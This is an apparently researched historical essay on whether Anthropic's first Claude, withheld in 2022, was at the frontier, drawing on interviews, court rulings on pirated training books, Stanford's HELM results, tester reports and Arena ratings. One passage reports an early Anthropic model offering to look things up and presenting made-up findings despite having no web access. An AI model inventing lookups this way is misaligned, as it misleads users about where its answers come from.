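The Amodeis said Anthropic was training large generative models and doing safety research on them. They said the models, like a computing cluster, were part of the infrastructure the rest of the work needed, and that the company would keep scaling them up. Dario Amodei added that Anthropic should not try to build models far bigger than other organizations', but that its safety work should use models "reasonably close to state of the art".

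He was describing what the company should do, not a model it already had, and he did not say how close "reasonably close" was. Still, a laboratory that only wanted to explain small models would have had no reason to set such a goal. Around the time Anthropic trained the first Claude, anyone who had heard the interview knew that the company meant to stay near the frontier.

He was less impressed by size alone. After listing GPT-3 and its rivals, he said of models that large, "It seems like everyone has one nowadays."

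Daniela Amodei gave listeners a reason not to infer much from Anthropic's lack of a product. To explain why Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, she imagined that it had built a language model whose answers seemed unsafe. Shareholders of an ordinary company might demand that it sell the model anyway, but Anthropic could do more safety research first. She gave no sign that such a model existed, but her example closely resembles what Anthropic later said it had done with the first Claude. She and her brother Dario also said that the company might deploy products "down the road" and should avoid creating excitement about giant models.

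### What Anthropic was hiring for

In May 2021, Anthropic said only that it was hiring researchers, engineers and "operational experts", and referred readers to its job adverts for more about its research plans. One advert mentioned "a few large-scale research efforts", which was a reasonable hint of large training runs, though the phrase could also describe research in other fields, such as physics.

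The Future of Life Institute interview gives a fuller picture of the openings in early 2022. Daniela Amodei listed several kinds of staff:

- **Engineers.** The company was "very bottlenecked" on them, because experiments on AI systems need a lot of custom software. They did not need experience in machine learning.
- **Security engineers.** The siblings' explanation was that a company building big models must stop bad actors from stealing them.
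- **Front-end engineers**, who build the parts of software that people see and use. They would work on interfaces and tools for Anthropic's own research.
- **Policy and operations staff**, along with a residency program for people from other technical fields.

The security job openings revealed the most, because a trained large model is a set of files that a thief could copy and run, while a company that publishes its methods and studies toy models has little to steal. However, the openings did not show whether Anthropic already had a large model or was preparing for one. The shortage of engineers also suggested large experiments, and was consistent with the gaps in the team that had come from OpenAI.

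Anthropic said that the front-end jobs were for building internal interfaces, and its researchers did need one for comparing the assistant's replies. In hindsight, the jobs are easy to misread as signs of a chat product, which needs the same skills. Neither the 2021 announcement nor the interview mentioned jobs in sales, customer support or product management, which an outsider might have taken as signs of a frontier model.

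### How many people worked there

Anthropic started with seven people. Daniela Amodei put the staff at about 35 in the interview, which she and her brother recorded no later than February 2022, since they referred to a paper published that month as still to come. When Anthropic announced its second funding round at the end of April, it said it had around 40 people and planned to grow further that year, but it did not set a target. A public figure for early 2023 is hard to find. If Anthropic had kept adding about two people a month, its average through April 2022, it would have had about 60 when it released Claude.

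Outsiders could not conclude much from these numbers. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, so a company of 35 was not too small to train a large model, though OpenAI's authors could rely on other colleagues and on computing systems that a startup had to build for itself. Many research institutes employ 40 people and have never trained a large model. The kind of work Anthropic's employees did was more informative, and the credits in the company's papers were a better source for that.

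### Paid workers and web crawls

Crowdworkers were using Anthropic's models before the April 2022 paper. According to the credits of Anthropic's December 2021 paper, Amanda Askell found and trained outside workers to talk to the models, and Mann built most of the software they used. In the interview, Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic's own scientists tested the models by asking how to take over the world, while hired workers asked which poison would kill a neighbor's dog.

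The workers saw more than any reader of the papers, but they could not tell the model's size from a chat window, and few would have had another assistant to compare it with. Universities also recruit workers on Mechanical Turk, so recruiting there did not by itself show that Anthropic was a frontier developer.

Collecting web pages can be more visible, because websites record visits from a program that collects pages from millions of them. But 55% of the training text for Anthropic's December 2021 models came from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that goes back to 2008. Website owners could see Common Crawl's visits but not Anthropic's later use of the pages.

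### The books in the training data

Anthropic disclosed in the appendix of the same paper that another 32% of the text, or 128 billion tokens, came from "internet books". It also drew on the Pile, a free collection of text from the research group EleutherAI. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, described its contents in enough detail for a reader to check whether the books could all have come from there. The largest set of books, Books3, takes up 100.96 GiB, with about a quarter of a token per byte:

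100.96 × (1.074 × 10⁹) × 0.2477 ≈ 27 billion tokens

The Pile's two smaller sets of books bring its total to about 32 billion tokens of books. Anthropic did not repeat any text, so about 96 billion tokens of books must have come from somewhere else. That is about 700,000 books at the average length of a book in Books3. Anthropic's tokens differed slightly from those Gao and colleagues counted, but not nearly enough to explain the difference in totals.

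A careful reader could have worked this out in December 2021 but would not have found it suspicious. Kaplan and colleagues had already tested their models on "publicly-available Internet Books", so the phrase sounded routine.

The likely source became public three and a half years later. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued on 23 June of that year, Anthropic downloaded books from three pirate collections:

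| Date of download | Collection | Copies of books |
|---|---|---|
| January or February 2021 | Books3 | 196,640 |
| June 2021 | Library Genesis (LibGen) | At least 5 million |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror | At least 2 million |

The court found that Mann made the first two downloads himself. It called him a co-founder, although he is not among the seven co-founders named in the company's prospectus. Anthropic kept all the copies in a central library and used parts of each collection to train models. LibGen is the most likely source of the missing 96 billion tokens, since Anthropic downloaded it six months before the paper, but the court did not say which books Anthropic used to train which models.

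*Order on Class Certification* (2025), issued the following month by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, shows that the collecting was deliberate. Before the last download, Anthropic's engineers compared the seven million books available with the five million they already had, then took only the two million they were missing. The co-founder messaged colleagues "[J]ust in time!" when he saw that the collection was ready.

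Outsiders had almost no chance of noticing that Mann had downloaded LibGen. He used BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of files from one another and can see each other's network addresses. Another user could in principle have seen the address Anthropic was using, but would then have had to trace it to the company. The messages became public only because authors sued.

Even the authors who sued Anthropic did not know at first how many books it had copied. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson's *Class Action Complaint*, filed in August 2024, relied on Anthropic's admitted use of the Pile to accuse it of stealing "hundreds of thousands" of books. The court's total was over seven million copies. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says the lawsuit alleged millions, which does not match the original complaint. The judge ruled that training on the books was fair use but that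 keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not, and the case ended in a settlement.

If outsiders had known about the downloads in 2021, they would have had an early sign that Anthropic meant to train large language models. At the average length in Books3, five million books hold about 680 billion tokens, far more than the 400 billion that Anthropic used for each of its first models, although many copies were probably duplicates. But text was easy to get, and having it did not show that a company could train a large model on it. The Pile holds about 260 billion tokens, nearly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, but Gao and colleagues said they lacked the resources to train a model of GPT-3's size on it.

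The lawsuit did not reveal what text the first Claude was trained on either. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing which text it used for various models, but took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when the judge ruled. But Anthropic downloaded the last two million books in July 2022, so it cannot have used them for the version of Claude it trained that spring.

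## Tests by people outside the company before release

In November 2022, Stanford University published a comparison in which an Anthropic model, Anthropic-LM v4-s3, ranked third of 28 models for accuracy. The most accurate was a model that any OpenAI customer could pay to use. By December some outsiders were using Claude itself, but Anthropic did not let them write about it until January 2023.

### An early test of truthfulness

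In February 2022, nine months before Stanford's comparison, Evans, Lin and Hilton compared new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at Anthropic supplied the answers from a 52-billion-parameter model, which Evans, Lin and Hilton did not use themselves.

The answers were more complex and factual than those of older models and included more disclaimers. Anthropic's model often offered to look something up and then presented its supposed findings, although it had no web access. Evans and colleagues counted these answers as false only if they contained a specific false claim.

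This was a poor test of how Anthropic's model ranked, because GPT-3, Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT all received the same prompts, while Anthropic used its own, which included examples of honest answers. Two of the companies were also involved in judging their own models, since Hilton worked at OpenAI and Kaplan commented on a draft. But the sample answers let readers see how Anthropic's assistant responded, two months before the company published its paper on RLHF.

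### How Stanford compared 30 models

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the problem of developers choosing their own tests. Before HELM, published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of HELM's main tests. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model and Google's T5 had no test in common.

About 50 people worked on HELM for a year and tested 30 models from 12 organizations. Anyone could download 10 of the models, and 17 were available through their makers' online services. Stanford needed special permission to use the other three, which were closed.

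HELM had 16 core tests, called scenarios, all in English. Nine involved answering questions, two ranking search results, two summarizing news and three classifying text, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. Another 26 tests examined particular skills and risks. HELM ran OpenAI's two code models only on the reasoning tests, so the main rankings covered the other 28 models.

For most tests, the prompt contained five solved examples followed by a new question. Every model got the same examples. The researchers repeated each test three times, normally with different examples each time, and used up to 1,000 questions per test.

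Anthropic's model may have received more examples in its prompts than the other models did in some tests. When the examples were long, the researchers used fewer of them so that the prompt would fit into the amount of text a model could read at once. Anthropic's model could read 8,192 tokens, more than twice as many as any other model in the comparison.

To rank the models, the researchers compared each one with every other on each core test and calculated its win rate:

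win rate = comparisons won ÷ comparisons made

A model could be compared with 27 others on 16 tests, for up to 432 comparisons. A win by a tenth of a point counted as much as a win by 30 points, so the ranking shows how often a model did better than the others but not by how much.

### Where Anthropic's model ranked

HELM measured accuracy on the original questions, on questions with changes such as typing errors (robustness), and on questions with changes such as a switch to another dialect (fairness). The robustness and fairness scores use the worst result for each question.

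| Place | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 |
| 2 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | Anthropic-LM v4-s3 | Anthropic-LM v4-s3 |
| 3 | Anthropic-LM v4-s3 | GLM (Tsinghua University) | Megatron-Turing NLG |
| 4 | OPT (Meta) | Megatron-Turing NLG | OPT |
| 5 | Cohere xlarge | BLOOM (BigScience) | BLOOM |

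These rankings come from a chart in the revised version that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) published the following August. Their written summary contradicts the chart by ranking Megatron-Turing NLG second for fairness, but Anthropic's model is in the top three either way.

The result was impressive for a model of its size, since Megatron-Turing NLG had ten times as many parameters. v4-s3 also needed only about a seventh to a third as much compute as Megatron-Turing NLG, if it came from one of the training runs in Anthropic's papers. The original GPT-3 came seventh for accuracy. Liang and colleagues suggested that training on human feedback had let Anthropic's model compete with a much bigger one.

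OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was well ahead of both, winning more than 90% of its accuracy comparisons. Anthropic's model did particularly badly against it in mathematics and other reasoning. The next table gives scores from the core and additional tests. Where the researchers did not state a model's score in their summary, the table gives the limit implied by their other figures.

| Test | Anthropic-LM v4-s3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | text-davinci-002 |
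|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 36.2% | At most 36.2% | 62.0% |
| NaturalQuestions, from memory | 28.7% | 38.5% | At least 38.5% |
| WikiFact (completing factual statements) | 22.3% | 34.3% | At least 34.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | At most 16% | At most 16% | 35.0% |
| Deduction puzzles in plain English | At most 29.4% | At most 29.4% | 65.1% |
| BBQ (questions about social groups) | At most 40% | 44.9% | 89.5% |

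On TruthfulQA, Anthropic's model came second, almost 26 points behind the winner. It usually beat Megatron-Turing NLG at answering questions. The main exceptions were NaturalQuestions and WikiFact, which tested how many facts a model had stored, and where the researchers thought larger models had an advantage. The model's weakness in mathematics was less surprising, since Kadavath and colleagues had reported the same problem in July.

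HELM also reported less flattering results for a company known for safety. On the core tests, Anthropic's model ranked ninth-worst of 28 for toxic output, although all the models rarely produced toxic text. It was good at writing realistic headlines supporting a given false claim. It was also one of the three models that reproduced the most copyrighted text word for word, which the researchers noticed mainly with popular books. They linked this to the models' high accuracy. Another possible reason is that books made up almost a third of the training text for Anthropic's first 52-billion-parameter model.

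An outsider could have read almost all of this in 2022. The first version, dated 16 November 2022, has the same scores and puts Anthropic's model in the same top three. The main relevant change is to the description of OpenAI's winning model, which the first version called "InstructGPT davinci v2" and listed at 175 billion parameters, with a warning that OpenAI had not confirmed this. The revision uses OpenAI's own name for the model and lists its size as unknown.

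### How Stanford got access

Anthropic let Stanford send questions to its model over the internet for free. The model handled about 842,000 requests, containing 768 million tokens, more than any other model in HELM. Liang and colleagues thanked Ben Mann, Jackson Kernion, Deep Ganguli, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of Anthropic for their help.

The company's chief executive therefore knew about the comparison, and Anthropic could choose which model to offer. Nothing in HELM indicates that v4-s3 was Anthropic's best model. The researchers also warned that the owner of a closed model could update it during the tests, but they assumed that this had not happened.

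Stanford was free to publish the results, and it released the models' answers as well as their scores. Readers who had seen only conversations from Anthropic's own data could now compare its model's answers with other models' answers to the same questions, though they still could not ask the model questions themselves.

Stanford's account of how Anthropic trained the model is less clear. An appendix to HELM says that Anthropic trained this family of models on human preferences and then with RLHF, as in its April 2022 paper. But the announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022), says that how the developers had done this kind of training "is not public knowledge". Both statements can be true, because Anthropic had published its general method but not the details of how it trained v4-s3.

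The model's age is also uncertain. The 2023 revision dates it to December 2021 and calls it the first model in the comparison to use RLHF. Anthropic's paper from that December describes the 52-billion-parameter base model, but the company did not publish RLHF results until April 2022. The appendix says the release date came from the April paper. The December date probably refers to the model family, so v4-s3 could be several months newer. An outsider could not tell whether Stanford had measured Anthropic's latest work or a model that was almost a year old.

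### What third place meant

Anthropic's model came third in HELM, but Stanford had no access to DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla or Google's PaLM. With those three included, Anthropic's model could easily have come sixth. The Stanford researchers expected Gopher and PaLM to be quite accurate, and Chinchilla had already scored more than five points higher on MMLU than the Anthropic assistant in the November paper by Bowman and colleagues.

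HELM revealed even less about how Anthropic compared with other developers of closed models. It tested only two other closed models, both made by Microsoft and Nvidia, and one of them had only 6.7 billion parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG was therefore the only large closed model to compare with Anthropic's.

Cohere's result is another reason for caution. Its largest model, with 52.4 billion parameters, came fifth for accuracy, although Cohere had raised about a quarter as much money as Anthropic. A company could evidently reach the top five without Anthropic's resources. Cohere was already selling access to the model, and nobody took its ranking as proof that the company had a secret frontier model.

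Small differences in score could also have been due to chance. With 1,000 questions, a score can easily be off by about three points in either direction. The researchers found that some of their repeated tests used the same examples each time, so the repeats did not measure how much scores varied with the choice of examples. The format of the questions mattered more. On one test, Meta's OPT scored 79.1% when it judged each possible answer separately and 30.2% when it saw all the answers together. A different format might have moved Anthropic's model up or down a few places, but probably not above text-davinci-002, which was far ahead on so many tests.

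HELM therefore gave outsiders good evidence that the Anthropic model Stanford tested was below the public state of the art, but much weaker evidence about Anthropic's best model. Liang and colleagues recognized the general problem and asked how anyone could test models "when we do not know they exist". By then, Anthropic had been holding back the first Claude for several months.

### Researchers who used Claude in 2022

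Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* states that the company had given selected outside researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it sold the model. These researchers worked on safety and the effects of AI on society.

Anthropic wrote this after July 2023, so outsiders could not have used it during the quiet period. The company did not name the researchers or say how many there were, in which month their access began, or whether they had to keep quiet. The statement shows that some people outside Anthropic knew about Claude, but there is no sign that any of these researchers published a test of it in 2022.

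### The closed test of Claude

Anthropic also began a private test with potential users and customers. Kowatek's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, a copy of a TechCrunch article from the day of the release, dates this test to late 2022. Fortune (2023) reported on 4 February that a limited test had started in January. The earlier date is more likely, because Riley Goodside wrote on 6 January that he had received access "a few weeks ago". Goodside worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reproduced his post. He was probably using Claude by the middle or end of December, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

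Testers used Claude through Slack, a workplace messaging program, and at first were not free to discuss it. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations*, they began describing it on Twitter over a weekend in January, after an embargo on media coverage ended. Scale AI wrote that it could publish its findings because Anthropic had changed its social media policies.

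| Date | What happened | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Goodside and other testers use Claude | Nothing from the testers |
| 6 January 2023 | Goodside posts an example of Claude's writing | Claude's name and what it could do |
| By 11 January | TechCrunch reports on the test | How testers got access and what they thought |
| 17 January | Scale AI publishes its comparison | How Claude's answers differed from ChatGPT's |
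| 4 February | Fortune reports on the test | Anthropic's plan to give more people access |
| 14 March | Anthropic releases Claude | The names of several business partners |

For most of 2022, the public did not hear about Claude because Anthropic had shown it to so few people. The embargo on testers hid it for only a few weeks. TechCrunch had asked for access and not received it, so it relied on what testers posted once they could speak. The news then spread quickly, and Slashdot, a technology news site, carried TechCrunch's report by 11 January.

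Several businesses also tried Claude in their products before the release. Anthropic said it had worked for "the past few months" with the note-taking company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Kowatek adds Robin AI, which handles legal contracts, and AssemblyAI. It also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying the company had spent several months investing in the systems needed to serve the model to customers.

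The partners do not seem to have published any tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* reports that Robin AI, a customer, said Claude was good at drafting, summarizing, translating and explaining difficult ideas. This praise appeared in coverage of the launch and did not compare Claude with another model. The Decoder also says that Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had put Claude into their products in the weeks before the release, so some of their users may have tried it before 14 March.

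### Early comparisons with ChatGPT

The most detailed test was Scale AI's comparison of Claude and ChatGPT, dated 17 January 2023 on Scale's blog. The testers gave both assistants the same prompts and concluded that Claude was "a serious competitor to ChatGPT", with improvements in many areas. They found Claude's writing longer but more natural, and thought Claude was more fun to use, though it also refused inappropriate requests more often. Claude made more mistakes in code, and both assistants were poor at logic and mathematics.

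Scale called its findings "early" and "informal", and its comparison was not a controlled experiment like HELM. Anthropic had given Scale access as a favor. Scale's evidence also overlapped with the posts by Goodside, who worked there. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that Claude was apparently better than ChatGPT, but its main source was Goodside, and its author had found little other information online. A reader who counted these reports separately would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

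From the testers' reports, outsiders could conclude that Claude was probably close to the best publicly available models in January 2023. They could not tell whether Anthropic had frontier capability, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 five months earlier and the testers could not compare Claude with it.

GPT-3 Demo's *Claude*, a catalog page that reproduces Scale's article, includes a statement from Anthropic that Claude was "a new, larger model" than the 52-billion-parameter v4-s3. Readers therefore learned in January 2023 that Stanford had not tested Claude and that Anthropic had built a model with more than 52 billion parameters.

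The article describes v4-s3 as a pretrained model, but Stanford described a model with RLHF. The name may have covered both a base model and an assistant built on it. If Stanford had received only the base model, Stanford's ranking would have understated what Anthropic could do with the same 52 billion parameters, and its explanation for the model's success would have been wrong. Stanford's description is more likely to be right because its researchers had worked with Anthropic's staff, but they could not inspect the model to check.

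Anthropic did not tell Scale how much larger Claude was. When Claude was released, The Decoder suggested, based on a recent research paper, that it had about 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. This was a guess, because Anthropic had not said that the model in the paper was Claude.

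## What Anthropic later said about 2022, and how Claude ranked after release

On 8 March 2023, Anthropic disclosed in only two sentences of *Core views on AI safety* that it had withheld Claude. They appeared in the passage about why the company rarely published capabilities research. Anthropic said it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It was now deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

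The claim that Claude was once ahead of its rivals comes from that phrase, which is more modest than later versions of the claim. Anthropic did not say whether Claude was ahead or behind, but it must have meant ahead, because it was worried about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Since the sentence refers to a smaller gap in March 2023, it also implies that Claude was still slightly ahead then. However, Anthropic was comparing Claude only with models the public could use, and did not claim to have had the best model in the world.

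### How the story developed

In July 2023 a New York Times reporter who had visited the company gave a different reason for the delay. According to *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Anthropic had built a version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out but held it back because employees feared how people might misuse it.

The fullest account is Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time magazine, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*. Perrigo spent three days at Anthropic's offices and interviewed Dario Amodei and nine senior employees. According to the profile, the company had about 50 people in the summer of 2022 and had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He feared that releasing it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he chose to do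 more internal safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right, but that "it's not totally clear-cut."

By February 2026 Amodei sounded more certain. In a podcast interview quoted by NDTV, an Indian news channel, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build AI systems safely. He thought the wait had probably given the world a few extra months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He also said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic alone was ahead.

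The story came up again when Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, described employees asking one another on Slack whether to release the model. Singh also reported that the founders had told investors they were prepared to make one decision again, apparently this one. They would have the votes to do so, because a company they own has 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, so outside shareholders could not force the company to sell a model it considered unsafe.

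### Spring or August

Anthropic dates the first Claude to spring 2022, but Perrigo puts it "some three months" before ChatGPT, which would be the end of August. In a timeline of the company, the AI commentator Thompson (2023) also gives August as the month when the first internal version finished training.

Both dates could be right, because "training" covers more than one stage. Anthropic could have trained the base model in spring and then spent the summer turning it into an assistant with RLHF. The weekly updates alone had taken about five weeks for the assistant in Anthropic's April 2022 paper. Or Anthropic may have had a first chatbot in spring and a much better one in August.

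Anthropic's staff size gives some support to a late-summer date for the decision. The company had around 40 people at the end of April and was adding about two a month, so it would have had about 48 by the end of August, close to Perrigo's figure of 50. This is a rough check on when the company debated the release, and it can't be used to date the training.

Anthropic made its statement within a year of the events and had its own records to consult, while Perrigo relied on what people remembered two years later. Spring is therefore the better date for the first trained version, and August is a reasonable date for a chatbot good enough that people argued about releasing it.

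The difference affects two of the later claims. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. The first Claude could therefore have been among the best models in existence for about three months if it was ready in May, but not at all if it was ready only at the end of August. Amodei's estimate that the world gained "a few months" fits August better, because a chatbot released at the end of May would have come out six months before ChatGPT.

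### Whether to believe the reasons

The accounts give different reasons: safety research, misuse and the fear of a race. These are compatible, and people at a company of 50 could easily have held all of them, but the emphasis shifted. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic expressed the worry about racing only in general terms, as a fear that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Amodei put it at the center in later interviews, after a race had begun.

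The March 2022 podcast interview is good evidence that Anthropic did not make up a noble motive afterward for a product that wasn't ready. In it, the Amodeis said the company should avoid creating excitement about giant models and might do more safety research on a model before selling it. They said this before Perrigo's date for the decision and possibly before Anthropic had trained the model. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so they could not have been making excuses for losing to it.

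Anthropic also faced practical obstacles. Its spokesperson said at the launch that the company had spent several months building the systems to serve Claude to customers, so it probably couldn't have handled many users in August 2022. An assistant that can talk to a few dozen crowdworkers still needs considerable work before it can be a public product. The fear of a race and the lack of a product team would both have been reasons not to release Claude then, and no public memo or vote from 2022 shows how much each counted.

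The commercial cost is also uncertain. Perrigo put it at billions of dollars, and Amodei told the podcast that the decision was "very commercially expensive". Both assume that Claude would have been as successful as ChatGPT. OpenAI had Microsoft's computers and an existing business selling access to its models. Anthropic had neither, and if its chatbot had become popular but kept breaking down, users might have switched to a competitor's.

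Perrigo reported that many people concerned with AI safety took the decision to withhold the model as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and acclaim, and trusted Amodei more than other chief executives because of it. The more powerful the model was, the more Anthropic gave up by withholding it. Anthropic therefore benefits from describing the model as powerful, which is a reason to check how powerful it was.

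Even the awe that Perrigo described is weaker evidence than it seems. Amodei had left OpenAI in December 2020, when GPT-3 was its best-known model. After that he presumably saw only Anthropic's own models and whatever other companies published or sold. A model could have been far more capable than anything he had seen and still been less capable than one OpenAI was training.

### The withheld model and the one Stanford tested

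No public test of the model Anthropic withheld in 2022 is known. The closest is Stanford's November 2022 comparison, HELM, in which the 52-billion-parameter Anthropic-LM v4-s3 ranked third for accuracy. If v4-s3 was the first Claude, then outsiders had a detailed test of it, which showed it far behind OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

In April 2022 Anthropic published a paper about a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF. The "first version of Claude", which *Core views* says was trained that spring, could plausibly have been this assistant under a name the company chose later. *Core views* doesn't say how large the first version was or that it had a new base model.

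The evidence that the first Claude was a different model from v4-s3 is somewhat better. Anthropic told Scale AI in January 2023 that Claude was a new, larger model than v4-s3. This settles the question for the version testers were using that winter, but not for one trained the previous spring. Perrigo's account also describes a newly trained system that astonished its builders, who had been talking to 52-billion-parameter assistants since 2021. Stanford dated the v4-s3 family to December 2021, before either of the dates for Claude. The first Claude was therefore probably a different and larger model, but the public record is not enough to show this.

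### How Claude ranked in 2023

Once Claude was on the market, other people could finally compare it with GPT-4. The best-known early comparison was Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor typed a question, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one, and only then learned which models they were. LMSYS turned the votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a visitor prefers A, with a tie counting as half a win, is

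P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Claude was missing from the first table, at the start of May 2023, and entered in the second, a week later.

| Model | Rating, 10 May 2023 | Rating, 25 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1274 | 1225 |
| Claude | 1224 | 1195 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1155 | 1143 |
| Vicuna-13B (the best model anyone could download) | 1083 | 1054 |

The first set of ratings implied that visitors would prefer GPT-4 to Claude about 57% of the time and Claude to GPT-3.5 Turbo about 60% of the time. In the second set, the figure for GPT-4 over Claude fell to 54%. Google's PaLM 2, which first appeared in the second set, ranked below Vicuna. Two months after its release, Claude ranked second in the Arena, with a rating closer to GPT-4's than to any lower-ranked chatbot's.

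These ratings also support what Anthropic wrote on 8 March 2023. GPT-4 was not yet public, and Claude's strongest competitor was the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT. Voters rated Claude a little higher than that model, so it was fair to say that a gap remained between the two. GPT-4's release made the statement out of date within a week.

Arena voters judged whole answers to their own questions, and a pleasant style could win votes. The gap between Claude and GPT-4 was wider on exams. LMSYS listed Claude at about 76% on the MMLU exam that June, about six points above GPT-3.5 and ten below GPT-4.

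Stanford evaluated Claude again in December 2023 with HELM Lite, a shorter successor to its first comparison. HELM Lite placed Claude 1.3, an update from the spring, well below GPT-4 but above Claude 2, which Anthropic had released in July. Arena voters also consistently ranked Claude 2 below the first Claude. Claude 2 did better on exams, so the likely cause of its lower rankings is a change in how Anthropic trained it to answer.

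### Working back to 2022

A ranking from May 2023 applies to a Claude that had almost a year more work behind it than the version Anthropic withheld. Willison recorded in October 2023 that Claude's training data ran to December 2022, with some knowledge of early 2023. That may describe Claude 2, the current model by then. If it also applies to the first release, Anthropic had trained that release on text that did not exist when it made the withheld version. Anthropic had also developed Constitutional AI in the meantime, and testers had been reporting faults since December.

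The later scores still help to limit estimates of how capable the first Claude was. It was presumably no worse than the 52-billion-parameter assistant that scored 61.9% on MMLU in Anthropic's November 2022 paper, since a company would be unlikely to build its reputation on a model weaker than one it gave to crowdworkers. It was also presumably no better than the Claude that Anthropic released after another year's work. Neither assumption is certain, because the assistant in the November paper may have been newer than the first Claude, and an update can make a model worse in some respects, as happened with Claude 2, although its exam scores rose.

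| Model | MMLU score | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant in the November 2022 paper | 61.9% | November 2022 |
| Chinchilla | 67.5% | March 2022 |
| PaLM | 69.3% | April 2022 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | Early 2022 |
| Claude, as released | About 76% | March 2023 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | August 2022 |

If these assumptions hold, the first Claude would have scored between 62% and 76%. The three rivals that already existed in spring 2022 fall in the middle of that range. GPT-3.5 is one of them because OpenAI said, when it released ChatGPT, that the underlying model had finished training in early 2022. So in spring 2022 the first Claude could have been a little behind or a little ahead of the best models at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and either would count as frontier capability as defined here.

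After August it would not. Even the top of the range is ten points below GPT-4's score, and the model that scored 76% was the one released in 2023. Amodei's remark that a couple of other companies could also see the power of the models is consistent with this, and if anything understates OpenAI's position by the autumn.

Anthropic's claim is more plausible if the comparison is with models the public could use. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was probably the strongest model available to ordinary customers from spring 2022 until the end of November. It had no chat interface, and it often needed careful prompting. The testers who tried Claude in the winter thought it was about as good as ChatGPT. If the summer version was even close to that, then for several months Anthropic had a better chatbot than anything on sale. But the testers used a later version, so this inference depends on how much Anthropic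 had improved Claude since the summer.

### What Anthropic told people in private

Some people outside the company knew of the plan, though not necessarily the model. Most of their accounts became public in or after March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than GPT-4. Several people objected that the company had promised never to do this.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled a long conversation with Dario Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. Gwern came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give the public only its second-best models. It would wait for someone else to release a stronger model before catching up, so that it could stay competitive without contributing to a race.

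According to others, Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in the first funding round, also understood Amodei to have committed Anthropic "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". A critic who later collected testimony about the company said that Nishad Singh, one of the FTX executives who invested in the second round, had a similar impression, and that Anthropic's leaders had given the same assurance to prospective employees and to other investors with charitable aims. Some of those people now thought Amodei had broken his word.

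Staff disagreed about what the company had promised. One researcher said that before he joined Anthropic in 2023, he had never understood the company to be ruling out advances in the state of the art. He described its approach as thinking carefully about when to release models and improving them for safety research. Other employees told a critic at a social event that holding back might have been a general aim a couple of years earlier but was never an explicit commitment. An outsider replied that another employee remembered the idea of holding back as widespread in 2022. After seeing that employee's words, the researcher said they described general thinking about strategy, not a promise.

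The evidence on both sides is recollection. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a 2024 forum thread, one participant summarized the critics' case and noted that nobody had quotations from the senior staff who had supposedly given these assurances. Gwern was writing more than a year after the conversation, and it is not clear when Moskovitz had his. Two people with different things at stake remembered much the same message, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but both could still have mistaken Amodei's description of current plans for a firm promise.

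The critics also cited a leaked pitch in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This sounds like a plan to win a race, but Gwern saw no direct contradiction, since a company can be far ahead in its own laboratory without releasing its best model. Others found it hard to believe that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised to keep its products second-best.

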